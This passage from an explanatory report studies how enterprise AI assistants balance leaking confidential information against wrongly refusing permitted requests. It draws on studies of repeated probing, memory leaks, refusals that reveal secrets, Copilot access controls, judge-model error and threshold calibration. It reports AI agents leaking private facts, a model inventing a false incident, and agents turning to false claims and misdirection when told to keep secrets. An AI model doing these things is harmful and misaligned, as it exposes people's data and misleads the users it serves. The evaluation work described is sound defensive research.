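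Generalising, such as giving a pay band instead of a salary, did badly in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues on replies that touched on a user's private facts. The table gives averages across their seven models after the follow-up questions. The leakage score counts an exact guess as 1 and a guess of the right category as 0.5.

| Instruction to the model | Leakage score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
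| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Generalise the fact | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Leave the fact out | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Substitute a plausible falsehood | 0.22 | 0.94 |

On average, generalising leaked more than leaving the fact out and was slightly less useful, so no cost ratio would make it the better choice. The scoring penalises generalising somewhat too heavily, because a truthful generalisation usually reveals the category on purpose. If a manager is entitled to know a pay band but not the exact salary, giving the band is a proper answer and should not count as half a leak. Generalising is a much weaker choice when the assistant does it only because it is unsure whether the asker is allowed to know anything.

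The falsehoods kept almost all of the usefulness, but Xiao and colleagues would allow them only for facts about the user, and only when the recipient has no legitimate need for the truth. One of their own examples breaks this limit. When a user's partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, the model blames an invented employee for an invented incident. An organisation that permitted such replies would soon have trouble trusting its assistant.

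### How lawyers weigh the same two errors

Privilege review is the closest precedent for setting a confidentiality threshold by cost. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, often from collections too large for people to read in full. The side holding the documents must avoid both disclosing privileged ones and withholding too much. It must also list the privileged documents it withholds, so the other side can object.

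In *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege in E-Discovery*, Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) asked two lawyers and a technical expert to estimate the costs in a case they knew. All three estimated that having a senior lawyer check a document for privilege would cost $5. The last two columns below apply the rules for refusal and review to a document known to be relevant.

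| | Disclosing a privileged document | Wrongly withholding a document as privileged | Cost ratio | Withhold if the chance of privilege exceeds | Have a lawyer check if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | $600 | $150 | 4 | 20% | 0.8% to 97% |
| **Expert 2** | $100 | $10 | 10 | 9% | 5% to 50% |
| **Expert 3** | $1,000 | $1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Never |

The experts' ratios ranged from 4 to 1,000, but they were thinking of different cases, so they may not have disagreed. A firm therefore shouldn't borrow its cost ratio from someone else. The third expert had by far the highest ratio but no use for a $5 check, because wrongly withholding a document cost only $1, so the software could withhold any doubtful document.

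Oard and colleagues built these costs into a method called MINECORE. Two classifiers estimate the probability that each document is relevant and the probability that it is privileged, and the software picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Junior reviewers then check relevance wherever the expected saving is more than the $1 cost of a check, and senior reviewers check privilege wherever the expected saving is more than $5. The software ranks the documents by expected saving, so reviewers who run out of time have already done the most valuable checks.

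They tested the method on 199,328 news stories, using 120 pairs of news topics as stand-ins for relevance and privilege. With the first expert's costs, the method's median total cost was $73,000, compared with $94,000 for the classifiers alone and $248,000 for reviewing by hand. Reviewers checked less than 10% of the documents for relevance and less than 4% for privilege. With the second expert's costs, the method was only about 2% cheaper than the classifiers alone. With the third expert's costs, no documents went to reviewers, and the total was $10,000.

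Vinjumur suggests in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* that similar methods could work wherever a retrieval system must withhold confidential documents that are relevant to a request. An office assistant is such a system, but the methods would probably save less there than in the simulation. The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, and they worked through a fixed collection with nobody waiting, whereas every check makes an assistant's users wait longer for an answer.

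## What changes when people probe the boundary, and which secrets should not depend on it?

A leak rate describes one request, but a person who wants a secret can ask many times and needs to succeed only once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened on the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The middle setting leaks on 5% of forbidden requests, so 20 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time.

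| Setting | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Middle | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Strict | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

To keep the chance of at least one leak at 5% over 20 attempts, the assistant would need a leak rate of about 0.26% per attempt, roughly a quarter of the strict setting's rate.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 64% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Repeating the same words often brings the same reply, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. In the extreme case, 5% of forbidden questions would always produce a leak and the rest never would, so asking one question 20 times would work no better than asking it once. But a persistent person rewords the question and learns from each reply, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first.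 In POLAR-Bench, for example, a series of yes-or-no questions extracted more than any other approach.

### Leaks that build up in ordinary use

Leaks can accumulate even when nobody is probing. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. Models wrote messages for 10 invented users, each with about 147 facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. The same fact could be necessary in one message and improper in another. On average, a message needed about seven facts and should have left out about 84. GPT-5 labeled facts as necessary or improper while imitating people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the test used only the labels on which all three agreed.

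A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in at least one message where it didn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every prompt five times more than doubled the total, to 25.1%. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each run, about 40% would have leaked.

If all forty tasks had each leaked 0.1% of facts, as the first did, they could have exposed at most 4% in total. The actual total was higher, so the later tasks must have leaked more on average than the first. A firm that tested its assistant on one easy task would badly underestimate how much it would leak in a month of normal use.

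| Model | Facts leaked at least once in five runs | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The two columns can't be combined into a d′ because the first records the worst reply across all tasks and runs, while the second is an average over replies. The model that judged the messages counted a fact only if its whole value appeared, so partial leaks went unrecorded.

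The models often chose the right subject but the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it should not have had. More cautious prompts reduced leaks but also made the models omit necessary facts. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more facts that should not be shared to the memory, leaks rose steadily while the share of necessary facts disclosed stayed the same. An assistant that passed a test when it was new may therefore leak more after accumulating memories for a year.

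### People respond to the setting

The calculation that set the threshold by weighing leaks against over-refusals treated the base rate as fixed. In practice, staff learn what the assistant will answer, and some will probe more often if probing works.

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two ways of setting a fraud detector. Decision theory takes the probability of fraud as given, while game theory assumes that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the setting. In most circumstances the game-theoretic approach cost firms less, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too lenient.

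Suppose a leak is as bad as 100 over-refusals. With 10 forbidden requests a day, the lenient setting does as much harm as 220 over-refusals and the middle one as much as 250, so the lenient setting looks better. But if word gets round that the lenient assistant often answers, and forbidden requests rise to 30 a day, its harm rises to the equivalent of 620 over-refusals. The middle setting would have been the better choice. A firm can also make the opposite mistake. After a year at a strict setting, it may see few forbidden requests, conclude that the danger was small and loosen the threshold, not realising that the strictness had discouraged people from asking.

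van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, set out the model behind the comparison. A user gains some benefit from fraud and pays a penalty if the firm detects it. Fraud stops being worthwhile when

detection rate = benefit / penalty.

The firm's best plan is to set the detector at that rate and investigate every alarm. A higher rate would add false alarms without deterring anyone else.

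In that model, a detected fraudster keeps the benefit and is then penalized. A refused asker never gets the benefit, so with a correct-refusal rate *c*, trying is not worthwhile if *c* × penalty is greater than (1 − *c*) × benefit. If nobody follows up refusals, the penalty is zero and another attempt is always worth making unless the assistant refuses every time. To deter attempts, the penalty needs to exceed only a nineteenth of the benefit at the middle setting and a quarter at the lenient setting. Following up refusals could therefore deter more people than a stricter threshold.

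Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that the game-theoretic approach needs hard-to-estimate figures for each user's benefits and penalties, while decision theory needs only the probability of fraud. van Binsbergen and Marx reply that there is often no need to choose between them, because decision analysis gives the same answer if it includes the user's likely response. This works when one side moves first and the other can see what it did. An assistant roughly fits, since the firm picks a setting and staff discover it through use. The firm can keep the ordinary cost calculation, but should repeat it with a plausible base rate for each setting.

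They also note that an employer who inspects workers does better by committing to an inspection rate that workers can see. This is a reason to tell staff that someone reviews refusals, but it doesn't require the firm to publish the threshold.

### Acting on a pattern of refusals

At the middle setting, more than 95% of refusals are wrong, so penalising every refused person would mostly punish people entitled to an answer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in software that watches for hackers. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the software useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after a signal before acting. The best policy is often hard to implement, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than policies based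 on Bayes' rule or on a fixed number of strikes.

The running example shows why timing matters. If 1 user in 1,000 is seeking forbidden material, and the middle setting's error rates apply independently to each request, the chance that a user is seeking it is 4.5% after one refusal, 69% after two in a row, and 99% after three.

Refusals scattered over a month are much weaker evidence of probing. The firm's 2,000 employees each make about five requests a day. Over 20 working days, an employee who asks only permitted questions has a 32% chance of three or more wrong refusals, so a rule that flags anyone after three refusals, with no time limit, would flag about 650 innocent people a month. A rule that requires three refusals in one day would flag one innocent person every six or seven working days.

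Even that is optimistic, because wrong refusals cluster around certain users. A payroll officer asks about pay all day, and if the assistant keeps making the same mistake, the officer's record will look like probing. A sensible response to such a pattern is to have a colleague in security ask the user about it rather than lock them out automatically.

Another possible response is to make the threshold unpredictable. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) describes research in which randomising a detection threshold could force attackers into less efficient attacks. Randomising suits an assistant poorly if people can retry without penalty, because a person who keeps asking will eventually reach the lenient setting. It is safer to keep the same decision when the same person repeats a question.

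### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can itself leak a secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine configurations of AI agents that already had a protected value in front of them. In 52 of 895 adversarial trials, the final answer leaked the value, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. Counting every refusal as safe would have lowered the measured leak rate from 5.8% to 2.8%.

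More often, an assistant reveals the secret by giving its reason for refusing. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents dividing up work knew privately that an employee, Alice, did not want to be paired with Bob. Although they were instructed not to disclose personal information, 41 of the 135 agents that pursued the alternative task revealed this preference, usually as the reason for avoiding the other task. Only five mentioned the harassment behind it, but most of the disclosures appeared in a channel that Bob read.

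A refusal can also confirm that something exists. This matters for a merger, a redundancy plan or a disciplinary investigation, but not for a salary, because everyone knows that the colleague in logistics has one. Suppose staff ask 50 questions a day about whether the firm is buying some named company, and one of them names the real target. If the assistant answers "no" to the other 49 and declines to answer that one, it has confirmed the deal.

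The usual remedy is to "neither confirm nor deny" by giving all 50 questions the same reply. If one question a day is about the real target, this adds 49 over-refusals a day, since "no" would have been a proper answer to the other 49. If a leak is as bad as 500 over-refusals, the policy is worthwhile. If the real target comes up only once every ten days, the policy causes about 500 over-refusals for each leak it prevents, so it does barely more good than harm.

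The uniform reply has to keep the same wording, citations and timing. The firm also has to adopt it before there is anything to hide, because a sudden refusal to discuss acquisitions would itself reveal information.

A refusal should also be true. "I can't discuss possible acquisitions" is honest whether or not there is a deal, while "there is no such file" may be a lie. *Trilemma* found that adding a confidentiality instruction reduced the share of agents that avoided deception from 38% to about 20%, with increases in both false claims and misdirection.

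Vague refusals make things harder for people with a right to the answer. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, tells users when it has left out some relevant content because of their organisation's data loss prevention (DLP) policy. Administrators can now choose where the link in that notice leads, which helps a payroll officer find the right person to ask. The notice also reveals that relevant content exists, and excluded items still appear in the citations, according to Microsoft's documentation. This disclosure is limited because Copilot draws only on files the user already has permission to open. An assistant that could search everything and then decide what to withhold should not give such a notice about a merger.

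### The argument for a hard barrier

If the assistant never receives a document, users can't extract it by rewording their requests. The assistant also can't tell a document it isn't allowed to see from one that doesn't exist, so "I found nothing you have access to" is truthful in both cases.

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue that confidentiality requires software to check a file's access control list before any of its text reaches the model. Filters, data loss prevention tools and special training only make leaks less likely, whereas an access control list states exactly who may open a file.

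Access checks should cover everyone involved, not just the person typing. If a manager asks the assistant to draft a reply to a supplier, it should use only documents that both of them may open. To use anything else, it needs the manager's explicit consent. If it sends messages without human review, it must leave out any document they can't both open.

Their main objection to filters is that they examine text without information about its source. A filter may detect a revenue figure, but not that the figure came from a file the recipient isn't allowed to see. Outsiders can also plant instructions in messages the assistant reads, and the resulting disclosure may look harmless even to a person who checks the draft.

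Under the same principle, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was trained on. Training on more of the firm's documents therefore leaves fewer people who may use the model. Microsoft sells Copilot Tuning, which uses this method, so Bhatt and colleagues have an interest in the argument. Their argument is still a good reason to teach confidentiality with invented records instead of real ones.

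Li and colleagues take the opposite approach and train authorisation into the model. But even if such a model answered only 1 in 1,000 forbidden requests, someone who made 700 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Updating a model can also change its judgement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the CIMemories test and found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at telling necessary disclosures from improper ones. In one example, the fine-tuned model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

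A barrier also causes over-refusals. If a supplier cannot open any of the firm's files, an assistant that replies to suppliers automatically could not use even the price list it was supposed to quote. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that access lists change and can be wrong, and they guarantee only that the assistant follows the list.

### When permissions are too wide

Microsoft 365 Copilot can reveal information to the wrong people when the access list is wrong. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot draws only on organisational data the user already has permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, because of sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft says this oversharing is one of the most common risks in introducing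 Copilot.

The headline refers to a video sketch in which an employee asks for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that she is about to lose her job. Michael Bargury told John that he had seen many cases of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no count, and his company, Zenity, benefits from the concern because it sells monitoring for AI agents.

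His explanation is more useful. Permission systems relied partly on searching being slow, because few people would spend days opening old folders to find a salary list. An assistant can search those folders in seconds. The permissions haven't changed, but someone is now much more likely to find the list, even while looking for something else.

In these cases the access check worked as designed. The leak rate was zero when measured against the written permissions, but not against what the firm would have wanted. Bhatt and colleagues' rule would not have prevented these leaks, because the employee was on the list.

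### When labels and exclusions are wrong

Firms can add a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing files with certain sensitivity labels. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because a project group gained access to it three years ago. The rule stops Copilot from summarising the papers, but the analyst can still open them until the firm removes the analyst's access.

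The exclusion depends on the label instead of the asker, so it can cause both errors:

- **Missing labels cause leaks.** A rule based on labels does nothing for an unlabelled file. Microsoft plans a control for its Cowork tool that would exclude unlabelled files and emails already classified as sensitive, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. It would depend on software that recognises sensitive content, so the barrier would again have a false-positive rate.
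- **Excessive labels cause over-refusals.** A finance director covered by the rule can't get a summary of the board papers either. Labels also spread. Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label in the material it used, as Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports. The label reflects where the content came from, not what it says. A harmless timetable drafted from a confidential plan could therefore become confidential, and Copilot might then be unable to use it.

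Exclusions can also fail because of gaps or errors in the software. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that enforcement covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive until an update extended it to local files and other locations. In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat use confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rules. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the error on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory dates from 3 February. The error probably revealed little to anyone new, because the folders were the users' own. But a faulty rule can miss every forbidden request of a certain kind until someone notices, whereas a model at the middle setting misses one in 20.

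### Which secrets need a barrier

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls wherever a security requirement can be expressed outside the model, and probabilistic controls for the rest. For an office assistant, material qualifies for a fixed control if the firm can write down who may have it without mentioning why they want it.

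Merger papers pass this test because only a short list of people work on the deal. Passwords, redundancy plans, open disciplinary cases and one client's files when another client's team is asking also pass. Few people need answers from this material, and a single leak can cause most of the harm. The assistant should be unable to retrieve it for anyone outside that short list, and the firm should check the permissions before connecting the assistant.

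Access controls protect salaries only in part. They can keep pay records from a curious teammate, but not from a payroll officer who looks up a neighbour's salary. Whether that lookup is acceptable depends on its purpose, so it still needs judgement, backed by a log that someone reads. Judgement is also needed for documents that mix public and private passages, and for messages containing information that the user may see but the recipient may not.

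A barrier that stops the clear cases lets the firm use a more lenient threshold. Suppose correct permissions stop 9 of the firm's 10 daily forbidden requests. At the lenient setting, the assistant would then leak once every five days and wrongly refuse about 20 people a day, compared with one leak every two days and about 200 wrong refusals a day at the middle setting without a barrier. The remaining request is probably harder to judge than the others, but the assistant could miss it half the time and still leak no more often than at the middle setting without a barrier. The lenient setting would stop reducing over-refusals only if the permissions were so narrow that they wrongly blocked another 180 requests a day.

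## How much testing does it take to know the two error rates?

The error rates of the lenient, middle and strict settings are exact only because they are invented. A real firm has to estimate its assistant's error rates from a limited number of tests, and rarer errors take more tests to estimate.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm tries 300 forbidden requests and the assistant leaks on none of them. The leak rate may still not be zero. If it were 1%, about one run of 300 in every 20 would contain no leaks by luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which a clean result would be that unlikely. For *n* independent requests it is

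1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3 / *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a trial without complications doesn't prove that a treatment is free of them.

| Forbidden requests tested, with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
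| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of clean cases as 299 for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. To protect a secret from someone who makes 20 independent attempts, the firm needed a leak rate of about 0.26% per attempt, which would take nearly 1,200 clean cases to show. Cases in which the assistant never reached the confidential material shouldn't count towards the total, for the same reason that the Singapore and Korea institutes left them out of their safety scores.

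If the assistant leaks on 3 of the 300 requests, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 15 leaks, it runs from about 3% to 8%. A test of this size can usually distinguish the strict setting from the middle one, but it can't show whether the strict setting's leak rate is 1% or nearly 3%. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 cases for each version.

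Permitted requests are much easier to collect, but some uses of the over-refusal rate require a very precise measurement. The firm's estimate of its base rate doubled when it measured the over-refusal rate as 1.9% instead of 2%. Measuring a 2% rate to within 0.1 points takes about 75,000 permitted requests, or a week and a half of working days.

The firm must also fix the number of cases in advance, because the simple bound no longer holds if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop (*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, 2026). A tester who keeps going after a leak and stops after a run of cases without one will get reassuring figures for almost any assistant.

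### When test cases resemble each other

If 10 forbidden requests arrive a day, collecting 300 would take a month, and someone would have to find them among 300,000 others. Most firms will therefore write their own test requests, often by rewording a few templates. But if the assistant refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the next too, so the second test adds little information.

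Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With *m* versions of each template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of cases is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ].

Suppose the 300 cases are ten versions each of 30 templates. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the cases provide as much information as about 158 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. If all ten versions of a template always gave the same result, the cases would provide only as much information as 30 independent cases, and the bound would be 9.5%. These bounds are approximate, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the clustering to calculate the final figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar adjustment for the margin of error on an average score.

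Error rates can also be confusing when testers sample several replies to each request. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. The share of replies that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but a reader can calculate only the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful reply. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Repeating it means starting again from the beginning.

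Adding more cases of the same kind can't fix a test that differs from real use. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error. Even that population may not include the questions staff ask. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds that ordinary confidence intervals ignore the effects of rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or using another judge model. More data narrows the interval, even though a different wording would have changed the estimate.

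### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many firms will have a language model judge which ones leaked. Suppose the true leak rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of leaks but also flags 5% of clean answers. Out of 1,000 answers to forbidden requests, it flags on average 9 of the 10 leaks and 49.5 of the 990 clean answers. The measured leak rate is then 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

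If the firm knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here that gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It is the same correction used to recover the base rate from the share of requests refused, and it is just as sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If the firm believed the false-flag rate was 4% instead of 5%, the corrected leak rate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be negative.

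The firm can measure the judge's errors by having people label some of the answers it judged. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends doing this on a representative sample. But if the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 200 clean answers, its false-flag rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, and the corrected leak rate anywhere from zero to about 4%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 pairs of similar review comments and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. A leak judge with those error rates would measure a leak rate of 4% when the true rate was 1%.

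In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an interval that includes uncertainty about both the judge and the test. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining human labels between clean and leaked answers to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example with a 1% leak rate, their formula would put about 70 clean answers in the sample for every leaked one, because false flags cause nearly all the uncertainty.

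When leaks are rare, having a person read every flagged answer is usually better. The reviewer would read about 59 answers per 1,000, discard the false flags, and confirm about 9 leaks. Dividing 9 by the judge's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 10 leaks in total. The firm then needs to know only what share of leaks the judge misses, which it can measure by testing the judge on answers known to contain a leak.

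Researchers disagree about when a firm may reuse its measurements of a judge. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the test has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the labelled sample, while several rival methods become biased. This requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate exceeded its false-flag rate by 38 points for one model's answers and by only 9 points for another's. Using one set of judge measurements for two models could even rank the worse one higher, with an interval that excluded the correct order. A firm that replaces its assistant should therefore measure the judge again on the new assistant's answers.

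Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and refines it using the judge's verdicts on a larger set. PPI++ worked better with weak judges, but it needs new human labels for each model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes other methods that get more precision from the same labels.

No correction works if the judge flags nothing. In one batch from *Catching One in Five*, the automated check passed all 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the check that approved conversations never used the scores. A firm should therefore run a few known leaks through its whole grading process, not just the judge. Human labels also need checking, because when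 two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

Asking the same judge to rate an item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of an item by one model carry as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

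Suppose the firm scores 100 permitted requests and sets the threshold just above the highest score, so the over-refusal rate on those requests is zero. But if the next permitted request comes from the same source, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of the 101. The expected over-refusal rate on new requests is therefore about 1%, or 100 wrong refusals a day.

The same thing happens, less visibly, whenever a firm tries many thresholds and reports the best result, because the winning threshold partly fits chance features of that sample. The firm should choose the threshold on one set of requests and measure both error rates on another, keeping all versions of a template in the same set. If it changes the threshold after seeing the second set's results, it needs a third set.

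### ConformalGuard

A method called conformal calibration turns the argument about the 101st request into a rule for setting the threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. The operator first fixes the scoring model, then scores a calibration set of *n* legitimate emails. For each new email, the software calculates

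*p* = (1 + number of calibration emails that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

It acts if *p* is at or below a target, such as 1%. With 2,000 calibration emails, that means it acts only when at most 19 of them score at least as high as the new one. In an assistant, the calibration set would be permitted requests, and the action would be a refusal.

The method guarantees that the chance of acting on a legitimate email is no higher than the target, however the scores are distributed. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of arrival of the new legitimate emails and the calibration emails is equally likely. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a 1% target, one of the scorers had an average false-positive rate of 0.6%, but with only 100 calibration emails the standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so an unlucky set could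 push the rate above the target. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 calibration emails.

The study compared the method with a threshold chosen in the usual way on a validation set, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The dataset had 39,935 public emails. The scorers were two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

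| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: caught | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of adjusting scores, changed nothing for Claude or GPT-4o. Both models gave round scores such as 0.9 and 0.95, and neither method can separate emails with the same score. The conformal threshold can't either, so GPT-4o's threshold had to move to a much stricter score, and the model caught a third fewer emails. Averaging three randomised runs gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores and raised the share it caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

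Chance is very unlikely to explain Claude's fourfold overshoot. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold that flags 4% of such emails would have flagged about 68 of them, while a 1% target allows only 17. The ordinary threshold probably landed on a score that many emails shared and flagged them all. A firm could avoid this by counting the ties. Conformal calibration does that automatically, but its advantage over a carefully chosen ordinary threshold is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The two methods gave nearly the same results with BERT, whose scores rarely tie.

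The guarantee covers over-refusals but not leaks. The same rule could cap leaks if the firm calibrated it on forbidden requests instead. But a 1% cap would need at least 99 of them, and they would have to resemble the forbidden requests people really make.

### One threshold for many sources

A firm that applies one threshold to every department relies on it working for different kinds of text. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested this for their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules. They pooled 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets and chose the single threshold with the best F1 score among those that flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks. Without the cap, it caught 98.9% and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts.

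The cap applied to the pool, not to each source. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts, the detector flagged 2.7%. The best threshold also differed between sources, sometimes in opposite directions:

- On ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing format, F1 was only 74.6%. It rose to 83.6% with a looser threshold that flagged 7.9% of harmless prompts.
- On BIPIA, F1 rose from 80.2% to 91.9% with a stricter threshold that flagged none.

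Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose these adjusted thresholds on the same samples they used to score them, so the gains are somewhat too large. BIPIA also has only 125 samples.

The threshold varied even within the pool. When they split the data into five parts and chose a threshold for each without the cap, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. They describe this as tight clustering, but the range is wide. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, so the exact threshold hardly mattered for that measure. It would matter more to a firm with a strict limit on one error rate. Such a firm should check that it meets the limit for each department or type of document separately.

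### How a threshold drifts

A threshold that works when tested can stop working even if no one changes it. A new group of users may ask permitted questions in unfamiliar ways, or an acquisition may bring in personnel files with a different layout. A model update can shift every score, so that a threshold of 0.4 no longer gives the same error rates.

When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. By their bound, if 5% of permitted requests are of a kind missing from the calibration set, an over-refusal rate capped at 1% could rise to as much as 6%. Whenever the model or its prompt changes, they recommend collecting new legitimate examples, scoring them and resetting the threshold before release.

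Counting daily refusals would reveal a rise in over-refusals but not a rise in leaks. If the over-refusal rate at the middle setting doubled, the assistant would refuse about 409 requests a day instead of 209, and the firm would notice at once. If the leak rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the assistant would refuse one fewer request every two days, which the firm would miss because the total varies by far more than that from day to day.

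### Finding leaks among the answers

Refusals are easy to audit because there are few of them and most are wrong. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 200 can estimate the share of wrong refusals quite well. Appeals reveal some mistakes sooner, but only from people who appeal, so they can't replace the random sample.

To find leaks, a reviewer has to read the assistant's answers. At the middle setting, the assistant gives about 9,790 answers a day and leaks once every two days, so the reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 random answers, on average, to find one leak. At 12 answers an hour, that would take more than 1,600 hours.

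A stratified audit samples risky answers more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates every day what share of the content people saw broke the platform's rules. The chance of selecting an item depends on how many people saw it and on a model's risk score. Each selected item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't bias the estimate. Using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

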